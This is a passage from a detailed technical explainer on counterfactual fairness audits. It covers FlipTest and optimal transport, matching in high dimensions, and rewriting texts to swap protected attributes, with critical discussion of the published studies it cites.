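so the flipsets are equal in size exactly when the model satisfies statistical parity (also called demographic parity). This says nothing about the quality of the pairing, because it holds for every one-to-one pairing. In the bank example, the most expensive pairing in the table produces two negative flips and one positive one. The difference is still 1, but the flips involve all three women instead of one.

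The last step is a *transparency report*. For every feature, FlipTest averages x − G(x) and the sign of that difference over the members of each flipset, then ranks the features by these averages. A high rank means that the flipped people differ from their counterparts on that feature by a large amount or very consistently, though the model may be using something correlated with it instead.

In the hair-length simulation described earlier, the model hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women. Despite these similar rates, FlipTest found 1,215 women who were hired when their counterparts were rejected, and 715 who were rejected when their counterparts were hired. The 1,215 had longer hair than their counterparts, by 1.6 standard deviations, and the 715 had less work experience, by 1.3. The two flipsets differ in size by 500, or 5% of the women, but the hiring rates differ by only about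 3 points. These two differences would be equal if the pairing were exact, so the generator has added an error of about two points.

### The Chicago test and its control

The Strategic Subject List is a set of Chicago arrest records compiled to predict who would be involved in violent crime, as a victim or a perpetrator. Black and colleagues deliberately built a biased classifier on this data. It labels a person high risk if

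−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

with both features rescaled to the same spread. Race is not an input, but narcotics arrests are weakly correlated with it (0.12).

The classifier labelled 3,683 Black subjects as high risk, and 1,290 of these (35%) became low risk when FlipTest mapped them to white counterparts. Only 4 of the 37,877 labelled low risk became high risk. The transparency report ranked narcotics arrests first, so FlipTest detected the bias the researchers had planted.

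Some flips come from the generator's errors rather than from the model. To see how many, the researchers drew 10,000 points from each of two identical distributions. An exact map between them would eventually produce no flips as the samples grew. The researchers found flipsets of 167 and 148 points. They describe each as about 3% of the data, but the flipsets are 1.7% and 1.5% of 10,000, and only their sum is about 3%.

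The 1,290 people in Chicago are 3.1% of all the Black subjects, less than twice the share in the larger control flipset, so the flipset's size is weaker evidence than the raw count makes it seem. However, the control used an unusually convoluted classifier to magnify errors, so the noise in Chicago was probably lower. The imbalance is much stronger evidence, since Chicago's flips split 1,290 to 4 while the control's split almost evenly.

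### Why the counterpart may be the wrong person

Optimal transport reproduces the other group's distribution, but this doesn't determine which individuals correspond to each other. The earlier example with two salary equations, one of which reversed everyone's order, shows the same problem. Optimal transport excludes the reversed order because it has a higher transport cost, not because of any evidence about individuals.

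The generator also has to reproduce differences between the groups that the protected attribute didn't cause. In a second Chicago test, Black and colleagues mapped only the people whose original score was high. The 629 white subjects in this category were all quite young, while the 5,335 Black subjects had a wider range of ages. The generator therefore appears to have turned some older Black subjects into younger white ones, although being Black had not made any of them older. The classifier relies mostly on age, and 102 Black subjects it had labelled low risk received high-risk counterparts. The researchers warn users about this behaviour.

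They also say that FlipTest is meant to reveal patterns that may indicate discrimination, not to demonstrate a causal link. They add that US disparate impact law, the counterpart of indirect discrimination, doesn't require a causal relationship with the protected status. That is a fair defence of FlipTest as a screening tool, but it means that a flip can't answer the counterfactual question they start from.

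In practice, transport and causal models sometimes give similar results. On the law school data, Black and colleagues found a negative flipset of 835 people with transport and 811 with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues, and both positive flipsets were empty. But the people flipped by transport tended to have higher grades and test scores, so the two negative flipsets contain partly different applicants. In Majumdar's tests, FlipTest's error was close to the correct causal model's on the law school data (0.30 against 0.27) but more than three times as large on COMPAS.

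### When transport and causal models agree

De Lara and colleagues worked out conditions under which optimal transport and a causal model must produce the same counterfactuals. The causal graph must have no loops, nothing in the data can cause the protected attribute, and no hidden factor can be linked to both that attribute and the other features. A person's record must determine their background factors. Finally, the causal model's map from one group to the other must be the gradient of a convex function, as every optimal transport map with squared-distance cost is.

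Linear models with additive background factors meet the last two conditions. The loan society is one such model. Each woman's counterfactual adds 15,000 to her salary and 5,700 to her balance, and transport would recover exactly these shifts. Subtracting the women's averages from the men's would give the same result, as De Lara and colleagues point out for this class of models.

They also give a model in which the two disagree, and a version with numbers shows why. Suppose sex has no effect on experience, but men earn a premium of e²/5 thousand, where e is their years of experience. One woman has 5 years of experience and earns 50,000, so as a man she would have 5 years and earn 55,000. Another has 10 years and earns 40,000, so as a man she would have 10 years and earn 60,000. Let these two men be the only ones in the data. With squared differences in years and thousands, the correct pairing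 costs

5² + 20² = 425

and the swapped pairing costs

(5² + 10²) + (5² + 15²) = 375

Optimal transport produces the swapped pairing, which gives the first woman five more years of experience and the second five fewer, although sex never influenced experience. FlipTest's cost, which adds the differences before squaring, happens to produce the correct pairing here (425, against 625 for the swap). Measuring experience in months would also produce it. A person's counterpart can therefore depend on the choice of cost and units.

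*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) narrowed the agreement further. It proved that, in a causal model without loops, optimal transport gives the causal counterfactuals only if each feature's new value depends on its own old value alone and never falls as that old value rises. The premium above fails this test because a man's pay depends on his experience as well as on what he would have earned as a woman. With three or more groups, optimal transport may also give one result when it changes someone from Black to white directly and another when it goes by way of a third group. A causal model gives the same result both ways, so it could not have produced such maps.

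If any one-to-one pairing is allowed, a company could choose one that hides discrimination. De Lara and colleagues proved that every classifier satisfying statistical parity passes the counterfactual test under some pairing. For example, if a bank approves 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, it can pair approved women with approved men and refused women with refused men, so that both people in each pair get the same decision. De Lara and colleagues argue that anyone who uses such a pairing must be able to justify it.

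### Transport in causal order

A partial remedy is to adjust the features one at a time, causes before effects. *Sequential transport*, which mathematicians know as the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, does this by preserving a person's rank at each step. If e is a woman's experience, t her pay and e′ her adjusted experience, her adjusted pay t′ is the value that satisfies

P(pay ≤ t | experience = e, woman) = P(pay ≤ t′ | experience = e′, man)

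A woman who earns more than 70% of women with her experience receives the salary that exceeds those of 70% of men with her adjusted experience.

In the two-woman example, the first step matches 5 years of experience with 5 and 10 with 10, and the second step finds the right salaries. Matching on pay first would repeat the earlier wrong pairing of the lower-paid woman, who has 10 years of experience, with the lower-paid man, who has 5. The method therefore needs a causal order, and getting that order wrong can produce the wrong counterpart.

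Sequential transport doesn't need the causal model's equations, because it learns the distributions from the data. De Lara and Ganassali proved that it matches some causal model with the chosen graph whenever that graph is compatible with the data. It matches the true model if each background factor pushes its feature in the same direction for everyone. That condition rules out the reversed order by assumption, as additive equations do.

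Rank is harder to preserve when many people share a value. In one simulation by Black and colleagues, a quarter of one group and half of the other have no prior arrests. Mapping the second group to the first while preserving rank leaves half of the second group's members with no arrests unchanged and gives the rest one or two, although their records are identical. An auditor can report only the probability that such a person flips. Unordered categories, such as occupation, have no ranks until someone imposes an order.

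The fairadapt package, based on Plečko and Meinshausen's method, uses the same rank-preserving idea. The user supplies a causal graph, and fairadapt adjusts only the features that the protected attribute influences in that graph. In the earlier bank example, age accounted for 5,000 of the 15,000 salary gap between male and female applicants. If age is in the data and the graph has no arrow from sex to age, fairadapt keeps a woman's age fixed and compares her salary with those of men of the same age, which gives a penalty of 10,000. Ordinary optimal transport would make her older and raise her salary by the full 15,000. If age is missing from the data, fairadapt would also use 15,000 and would wrongly count the woman on 80,000 as a flip, because she flips only if the penalty is above 11,600.

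## Why distances and constraints fail in many dimensions

Most of the examples so far have used two or three features. A real loan file can have a hundred, and an *embedding*, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, often has 768. Matching and constrained sampling both get worse as features are added, and the problems start well before a hundred features.

### How near the nearest person is

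Suppose an auditor wants to compare a woman with the 1% of men most like her. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the men are spread evenly, a cube that contains 1% of them has sides of length

0.01^(1/d)

where d is the number of features. That is 0.10 with 2 features, 0.63 with 10 and 0.955 with 100. With 100 features, the "most similar" men can therefore come from almost the whole range of every feature.

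Distances also bunch together. If the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random people averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). Its relative spread is

√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d)

or 82% for 3 features and 5% for 768. With 3 features, the nearest of 10,000 people is typically about a twentieth as far away as the average person. With 768, the nearest is less than a tenth closer than average, and the farthest is only about a fifth farther away than the nearest.

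This doesn't require normally distributed or independent features. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that if the relative spread of distances shrinks to zero as features are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. In their simulation of a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. The result was almost the same when every feature was correlated with every other.

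When everyone is about equally far away, small errors determine who is nearest, so rounding salaries to the nearest thousand could give a woman a different counterpart. Some people are the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls such points *nuisance hubs*. If one approved man is the match for 50 refused women, the audit reports 50 flips that all depend on his file.

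### Rules and plausibility

Acceptance rates multiply. If 20 independent rules each pass 80% of random draws, the share that passes all of them is

0.8²⁰ = 1.2%

or one draw in 87. That is affordable, since the auditor can discard bad draws without querying the model. With 60 such rules, only one draw in about 650,000 survives. Real rules overlap, which helps: if all 20 reject the same fifth of draws, 80% still pass.

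But more columns also need more rules. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, and one with 100 has 4,950. Even a record that satisfies a rule for every pair can combine three or four values that never occur together.

A minimum for joint plausibility, p(x | a), has a different weakness in that it can accept a record that resembles no real person. With 100 independent normal features, 98% of people are between 8.4 and 11.7 standard deviations from the record that is average on every feature. That record still has the highest p(x | a), so it passes any minimum the auditor sets, and a method that selects for higher p(x | a) will drift towards it.

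### A fair model that appears to discriminate

Inexact matches do more harm because their errors often don't cancel out. *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2006) explains why, in an analysis of studies that compare treated people with their nearest untreated neighbours. On average, a person's match lies towards the region where potential matches are more common. For example, a woman with an unusually low salary has more men just above her than just below, so her match probably earns more than she does.

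A hypothetical bank doesn't know applicants' sex. It approves everyone who earns at least 40,000 and rejects everyone else. Men's and women's salaries have the same distribution, with an average of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. The auditor matches each woman to the nearest of 10,000 men on 33 independent, normally distributed features, one of which is salary. By a standard approximation, the match's salary is on average halfway between the woman's salary and 60,000, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. The match for a woman who earns 30,000 therefore earns 45,000 on average and has a 64% chance of approval.

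The bank refuses 159 of 1,000 women but only 124 of their male matches. In about 100 pairs it refuses the woman and approves the man, and in about 65 it does the opposite. The bank treats everyone alike, but an auditor using a significance test that treated the pairs as independent would rule out chance and report discrimination against women.

Matching men to women would produce the same evidence of discrimination against men. If the bank's cut-off were 80,000 instead, the errors would make women look favoured. In the earlier loan simulation, the matches were good, so false flips came from people close to the cut-off. Here the typical salary gap within a pair is about 17,000, so a woman can be far from the cut-off and still flip.

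More data helps very slowly. Abadie and Imbens show that with N people and k continuous features, the gap between a person and their match shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/k)

Halving the distance to the nearest match takes 4 times as many people with 2 features and 1,024 times as many with 10. In the bank example, the matched man's salary is half as far from the average as the woman's. With a thousand times as many men, it would still be only about two-thirds as far. With N people and k features, the resulting bias generally shrinks no faster than N^(−2/k), while sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/2). With more than four features, the bias therefore eventually dominates, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong answer. An auditor who finds matches only for the women can avoid this with a large enough pool of men, but with 10 features the number of men has to grow faster than the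 fifth power of the number of women.

A simple check is to match each woman to another woman. Any flip between two women is a false sign of sex discrimination, and in the example this check would again give about 100 and 65. Situation testing already includes a version of this check, because it compares a woman's nearest men with her nearest women. That removes the error when the two groups are alike, but not when their averages differ. Suppose women's salaries average 50,000 and men's average 70,000, and each match again falls halfway between the woman's salary and the average of the match's own group. A woman earning 44,000 then has female neighbours who average 47,000 and male neighbours who average 57,000. With a cut-off of 50,000, the bank refuses most of the female neighbours and approves most of the male ones, even though it applies the same rule to both.

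### Groups that become easy to tell apart

Adding features makes matched people alike in more respects, but each new feature also carries a little information about who is a man and who is a woman. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that more features make it more plausible that a comparison has accounted for everything relevant, but less plausible that comparable people exist in both groups.

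The table shows how fast the overlap between men and women shrinks as features are added, even when the two groups differ on average by only 0.2 standard deviations on each feature. The features are independent and normally distributed. The last column gives the share of people whose features leave their sex in doubt, with a probability of being a woman between 10% and 90%.

| Features | Best possible accuracy in guessing sex | People with real doubt |
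|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | over 99% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |
| 768 | 99.7% | 0.8% |

No single feature here would look like a proxy. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, derived limits that don't assume a particular distribution. Suppose that everyone's probability of being a woman, given their features, lies between η and 1 − η. With p uncorrelated features of standard deviation 1 and groups of equal size, the average difference between men's and women's means can then be at most

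√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.84 standard deviations with 10 features, 0.27 with 100 and 0.10 with 768. Strongly correlated features weaken the limit, since a hundred copies of one feature give no more information about sex than a single copy.

A second result gives auditors a practical test. The share of people whose probability lies between η and 1 − η is at most

(1 − best accuracy in guessing the group) / η

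An auditor can train a classifier to guess sex from the other features. If it is right for 97% of new people, at most 30% of people have a probability between 10% and 90% of being female, given those features. Dropping everyone else, which D'Amour and colleagues call trimming, would limit the audit to a minority who are in some ways unusual for their own sex.

Poor overlap also makes attribute switching less reliable, since more of the switched records are unlike anything in the training data.

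### Exact transport and the average person

Optimal transport has to pair each person with someone in the sample, so we might expect it to show the same pull towards the average. Black and colleagues tested its stability with two groups drawn from the same multivariate normal distribution, for which the correct map leaves everyone where they are. They fixed one point, drew the rest of both 500-point samples 100 times, and recorded where the map sent the fixed point each time.

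When that point was one standard deviation above average on every feature, exact transport moved it towards the mean, and the effect grew with the number of dimensions. The generator used in FlipTest left it roughly in place. For a point at the exact centre, the counterpart varied much less between draws with the generator than with exact transport. Correlated features didn't change either result. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting by exact transport, which must send every point to another observed point.

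This supports using an approximation, though the test favours the generator, because the generator's training penalises moving people and the right answer in this experiment is not to move them. In the Chicago data, the generator moved people less than exact transport did on a sample of 2,000 (an average squared distance of 1.64 against 2.04). Exact transport may have been adding noise, or the generator may have stopped short of the other group's real distribution. The stability experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it has no gap between groups for the generator to cross.

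### Matching documents

Free text has no fixed columns, so an auditor must first turn each document into numbers. Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019), in *Matching with Text Data*, compared many ways of doing this on 3,361 news articles, 1,796 from Fox News and 1,565 from CNN. They tried 26 representations of three kinds:

- word counts (9 versions)
- topic models, which describe a document by how much of it belongs to each of several topics (12 versions)
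- averaged word embeddings (5 versions)

They combined each with five distances. The first two were straight-line distance and a version of it that allows for correlated features. The third, *cosine distance*, depends on the angle between two lists of numbers but not on their length. The fourth compared the articles' estimated probabilities of coming from Fox. The fifth sorted every number into bins and matched two articles only if all their numbers fell into the same bins.

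Of the 130 combinations, 13 produced no matches. The other 117 produced 30,647 different pairs, and 77% of those pairs each came from only one combination. An auditor who picks a single method will therefore mostly get pairs that other reasonable methods would not have produced.

The researchers recruited 505 people online to judge the quality of the pairs and dropped 52 who failed an attention check. The rest rated 505 sampled pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event), with about nine ratings per pair. Word counts with cosine distance did best overall. A version that gave rare words more weight found 582 pairs with an average quality of 7.06. A topic model with two bins per number found 1,605 pairs, but their quality was 1.41. A similar method with three bins reached 5.69 but found only 50 pairs.

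Word counts performed best despite having the most dimensions. Two reports of the same plane crash share a flight number and other rare words, which makes them far more alike than two random articles. Beyer and colleagues list near-exact matches as a case where nearest neighbours remain meaningful in high dimensions. Job applications don't normally include such matches, where a man and a woman describe the same career. Mozer and colleagues warn that their ranking may not carry over to other texts and advise researchers to run their own evaluations. For résumés, the raters would have to judge whether two candidates are equally qualified, which is harder than recognising that two articles cover the same story.

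### Why an embedding gives no neutral distance

In a table, an auditor can leave sex out of the distance and measure only the other columns. This isn't possible with an embedding, because its numbers jointly reflect a person's occupation, seniority, writing style and any signs of their sex. Suppose one man has the same experience as a female applicant but writes more formally, and another writes as she does but has three years less experience. Which man is nearer to her depends on the relative weight of experience and style in the embedding, and its developers had no reason to set those weights for a fairness audit.

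Résumé details that indicate sex also affect the choice of match. A woman's résumé that mentions a women's college and a netball team will tend to be closest to those of men with similar entries, who may be unusual among men. Removing everything that predicts sex is an imperfect solution, because in a segregated labour market it also removes a good deal of information about occupation.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same entanglement in experiments on text. When researchers estimate the effect of one textual feature without separating it from the rest of the text, the estimate is substantially biased. An embedding may also leave out something the audited model uses, as *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) points out for embeddings that cannot reconstruct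 the original text exactly.

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, regard how to represent meaning, topic and style together as an open problem, and advise against adjusting for all available text without human checks. Matched texts are easier to check than tables of a hundred numbers, because people can read a pair and see whether the match makes sense.

### Matches against texts written by a language model

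Instead of finding a similar document, an auditor can have a language model write one. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, compared the two methods using artificial texts whose true counterfactuals they knew. They wrote structural causal models for three tasks, including screening personal statements from job applicants. GPT-4o turned each set of values for variables such as sex, education and experience into a text of about 300 words. To produce the counterfactual, the researchers changed one value, updated the values that depended on it in the causal model, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and background details.

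They then measured how accurately each method estimated the change in a model's output. The table gives the average error over the three tasks, with 0 meaning a perfect estimate. The first column averages five audited models, and the others show two of them separately: DeBERTa, a small language model trained for each task, and GPT-4o, which was not trained for the tasks.

| Method | All five models | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
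|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, embeddings trained to predict the task's label | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted sex, education and so on | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, ready-made sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, ready-made DeBERTa embeddings | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Text written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Matching with specially trained embeddings did best, but much of its lead comes from audited models that had learned the same task as the embeddings. For GPT-4o its error was 0.48, against 0.53 for ready-made sentence embeddings. An auditor of a general-purpose model is unlikely to get the 0.16 in the middle column.

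In earlier work on restaurant reviews, by contrast, texts written by language models had beaten matches. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people had written the reference texts by editing the originals, and language models imitate such edits well. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's sex can also change their education and experience, so the reference is an adjusted comparator. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on which comparator the researchers treat as correct. Matching also had an advantage that it lacks in real audits, because every candidate text came from the same process as the text to be matched.

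### What the remedies assume

Real data often have far fewer independent directions than columns. In a simulation by Beyer and colleagues, up to 100 features all depended on the same two numbers, and nearest neighbours worked as well as with one or two features. Distances can also stay useful when data are clustered. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, even though all the points in a cluster are about equally far away. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) adds that neighbours can still reflect the true structure of the data even when noise makes up most of the distance between points.

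These replies are right about classification, where any member of the right cluster will do. An audit of one woman needs someone who matches her on whatever affects the model's output, and two people in the same cluster can be on opposite sides of a cut-off. Reducing the number of dimensions may not be enough. Beyer and colleagues compressed the descriptions of about 13,500 images from 256 numbers each to 64. For 15% of searches, at least half the images were still within three times the distance of the nearest one.

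Selecting features is safer when the auditor can query the model, because leaving out features that never change its output creates no false flips. This assumes that the auditor has tested the features in combination, since a feature may matter only for some applicants. D'Amour and colleagues describe a related way to preserve overlap, by assuming that group membership depends on only a few features or on a hidden factor behind them. The comparison is then valid only if those features or that factor also account for everything else that affects the outcome.

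Distances learned from past decisions can inherit the bias in those decisions. A distance trained on the audited model's own decisions would be worse. It could treat people as similar because the model gives them the same decision, and the flips would then disappear whether or not the model discriminated.

Averaging over several neighbours makes the result less dependent on any one of them. TextMatch, a method in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), uses a weighted average of the outcomes of several close documents instead of relying on the single closest one. But if all the neighbours are closer to the population average than the person is, their mean will be too.

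Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, propose estimating the error from inexact matches and subtracting it. Their theory assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the features. A yes-or-no decision changes abruptly at its cut-off, so an auditor should apply the correction to the model's score when that score is available.

If the auditor can query a model that takes tabular data, they can check a suspicious pair by giving the matched man the woman's salary and resubmitting his record. If the bank now refuses him, the salary gap explains the flip. With a résumé, the auditor can seldom replace a single entry this way, because the same career may appear in a job title, a list of duties and a covering letter.

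## Rewriting texts and images to change a protected attribute

A loan file usually has a single entry for sex, but a résumé can signal the applicant's sex in half a dozen places. Each piece of text that does so is a *cue*, and an auditor writing a counterfactual résumé has to decide what to do with every one. Take this invented applicant:

> Helen Marsh studied chemistry at Ashby Women's College, where she captained the netball team. She was a laboratory analyst from 2014 to 2019, took a year's maternity leave, and has run the laboratory since 2020.

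There are four common ways to produce a man's version. The last row gives one of many plausible results a language model could write.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Substituting one word | Helen Marsh studied chemistry at Ashby Women's College, where he captained the netball team. He was a laboratory analyst from 2014 to 2019, took a year's maternity leave, and has run the laboratory since 2020. |
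| Filling in a template | Henry Marsh has a chemistry degree and has worked in a laboratory since 2014. He now runs it. |
| Substituting several words | Henry Marsh studied chemistry at Ashby Men's College, where he captained the netball team. He was a laboratory analyst from 2014 to 2019, took a year's paternity leave, and has run the laboratory since 2020. |
| Rewriting with a language model | Henry Marsh studied chemistry at Ashby College, where he captained the rugby team. He was a laboratory analyst from 2014 to 2020 and has run the laboratory since then. |

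The first version describes a man called Helen who took maternity leave. With the template, Helen's version would differ only in the name and pronoun, but the template drops the college, the team and the leave, which are the details a biased model might react to. The third version includes an invented college and keeps the netball. The fourth reads best, but Henry now has an extra year of experience, which an employer could reasonably care about.

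### Word lists

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, swapped words to test toxicity classifiers, which predict whether an online comment is rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. To measure such differences, they defined a gap for each comment x,

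gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

where f is the predicted probability of toxicity. The baseline's average gap was 0.140 on real non-toxic comments and 0.180 on sentences made from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". Garg and colleagues measured it only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or punctuation marks), because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Helen's two sentences have 35 words.

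A swap test also covers only the words on its list. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues replaced each of 35 listed identity words with the same neutral marker before the model received the text. This necessarily reduced the gap for those words to zero, so an auditor using the same list would have concluded that the problem was solved. For identity words outside the list, the gap was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the baseline.

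The lists can be poor. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that some lists treat "nurse" as a word for women and one includes "cow" and "bull" as a gender pair.

*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extended the method to several words at once. Swapping one word at a time can turn "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" into a sentence about a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia's method changes words both separately and in combination, and uses a grammar checker and language models to remove unrealistic results. It also parses each sentence to avoid combining changes to people in unrelated clauses.

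Many of Lohia's replacements are antonyms from a thesaurus. The disability list replaces "medication" with "hindrance" and "depression" with "cheerfulness". In a clinical note, "the patient takes medication for depression" would become "the patient takes hindrance for cheerfulness", which the grammar checker might not flag.

On one set of online comments, changing several words raised the flip rate from 3.11% to 4.38%. Lohia interprets the higher rate as better detection of unfairness. But this rate, like Themis's score, counts a text if any of its versions flips, so adding versions to the single-word ones couldn't have lowered it, even if the added versions were all nonsense. Another variant also replaces words that influenced the model's prediction, turning "a polite white man" into "a rude black woman", so if the toxicity score changes, the most likely reason is the rudeness.

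### Pairs that should get different answers

All these tests assume that both versions should get the same answer. Garg and colleagues call a pair *asymmetric* when this assumption is false. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online and "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. An auditor who counts this pair as a flip penalises the model for a correct result.

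Garg and colleagues trained a model to give similar scores to swapped versions of a text, without accounting for asymmetric pairs. This brought the gap in scores close to zero. On toxic comments containing identity words, the model made 83 errors that the baseline hadn't, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these comments had asymmetric counterparts. The model also corrected 20 of the baseline's errors, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

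Their remedy is to focus on comments that human raters have labelled non-toxic, because a harmless remark about one group is usually harmless about another, whereas an insult may depend on the group it names. But a non-toxic comment about "black power" may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

In medicine, asymmetry often comes from biology. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, changes a patient's sex and first name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and history. It creates no counterfactuals for 22 case descriptions that involve pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian and prostate problems. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) leaves out cases that mention gendered conditions, menstruation or pregnancy before asking a language model to swap the patient's gender, "making no other changes".

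These exclusions are sensible because a pregnant patient has no male counterpart with the same condition, but they leave the audit with no evidence about care during pregnancy. An auditor could still compare pregnant patients of different races or check the model's advice against clinical guidelines.

### Rewriting with a language model

A rewriting model can change several related details together without a list of replacements. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes an early rewriting model trained on 98,000 demographic rewrites written by people.

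Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used a general language model instead. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model a few examples of rewriting, a comment, and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims".
2. Collect up to 16 attempts.
3. Keep attempts that score above 0.5 on both BLEU, which measures shared wording, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. A small classifier also checks whether the text still refers to the group.
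4. Ask human raters whether the top-ranked attempt is fluent and consistent, whether it still refers to the group, whether it deserves the original's toxicity label, and how close its meaning is on a scale from 0 to 4.

Fryer and colleagues compared four methods on 200 non-toxic comments about Islam. A rewrite counts as usable if it is fluent, no longer refers to the group, should receive the same label and scores at least 2 for meaning. Polyjuice is an earlier text generator based on a smaller language model.

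| Method | Fluent | No longer refers to the group | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Substituting listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Rewriting with a large language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Plain substitution did best, partly because most of the listed words about Islam have a Christian equivalent. In smaller samples on other subjects, substitution succeeded for 50% of comments about Judaism, 50% about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and 35% about transgender people. Rewriting had almost the same success rates. One problem with substitution is that people rarely name the majority group. For example, replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" leaves a comment that is still about transgender issues, whereas people would ordinarily just write "athletes".

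The automatic ranking also performed poorly. Across the four subjects, 200 top-ranked rewrites failed the human check, but for 105 of them one rater found a plausible alternative among the lower-ranked attempts. Choosing those alternatives would have raised the success rate from about 48% to 75%.

A text pair that people approve can still differ in more than the protected attribute, because a meaning score of 2 allows a change of topic. One comment said that some people are born transgender and asked why this was a question of "left" or "right". The model changed "transgender" to "left-handed", which turned the question about politics into a pun. Fryer and colleagues present this as a good context-aware substitution, and such variety can help to reveal unexpected problems in a classifier. But if the classifier's score changes, an auditor can't tell whether the cause is the missing reference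 to transgender people or the pun.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. Among the usable rewrites of comments about Islam, replacing the Muslim term with a Christian one lowered a commercial classifier's toxicity score by 0.08 on average, rewriting with the language model lowered it by 0.15, and deleting the term lowered it by 0.17. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may associate all religion with toxicity. If so, swapping one religion for another hides most of the effect.

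Their instruction removes references to a group without naming another, partly as a safety measure to avoid generating new text about marginalised groups. Applied to Helen's résumé, it would leave the applicant's sex unspecified rather than change it to male.

### Newer systems and their checks

Real texts often involve several people, and a word list that changes every "he" to "she" changes all the men at once. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, needed to change each person's gender separately. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female narrator and a male or female opponent, and told it to change only the words that mark gender.

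Crowdworkers rated a sample of the rewrites 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness. In a separate check of 50 rewrites, all had the intended gender for the opponent and 92% had it for the narrator. Narrators write as "I", so their gender depends on fewer words. The four models under test changed their verdicts in 5% to 19% of comparisons, mostly in women's favour. The opponent's gender mattered more than the narrator's. Swapping every gendered word at once would have hidden this difference.

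Other systems restrict the edit and then check it. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a language model may only replace exact strings in the original text, and a second prompt rejects biological impossibilities, contradictory family roles, impossible ages and broken sentences. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses a language model to check that each altered call transcript keeps its original meaning. A check for impossibilities should catch a man on maternity leave, but it would probably accept the rugby-playing Henry, since nothing about him is impossible. Neither kind of check establishes whether his extra year of work results from being male.

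CAFFE, a testing framework by Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, generates its prompts from a list of 1,508 stereotypes. Each entry has a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. GPT-4o mini writes pairs of prompts about the topic, one for each group, to suit a purpose such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation. The researchers found that new prompts usually stopped adding much new vocabulary after about 12, so they generated 12 pairs for each stereotype and purpose. With four purposes, that makes

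12 × 1,508 × 4 = 72,384 pairs

The audited model answers both prompts, and the test fails if the similarity between the answers is below a threshold, here 0.9. Parziale and colleagues tried several similarity measures on a sample of 10,858 pairs. With GPT-4o mini as the audited model, 75% of pairs failed under latent semantic analysis, which compares texts using patterns in which words occur together. At most 6.3% failed under a measure based on embeddings from the language model BERT. They chose latent semantic analysis because it detected the most "fairness bugs". They had no independent record of which answers were unfair, so a measure that failed every pair would have ranked highest by this criterion.

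Some of CAFFE's pairs are also asymmetric. In one pair, the first question is how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is the same question about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss homophobia, which would be out of place in an answer to the second. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that differing answers can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgement to a human tester. Relying on a tester is reasonable when there are a few dozen failures to review, but not when failures make up three-quarters of the pairs.

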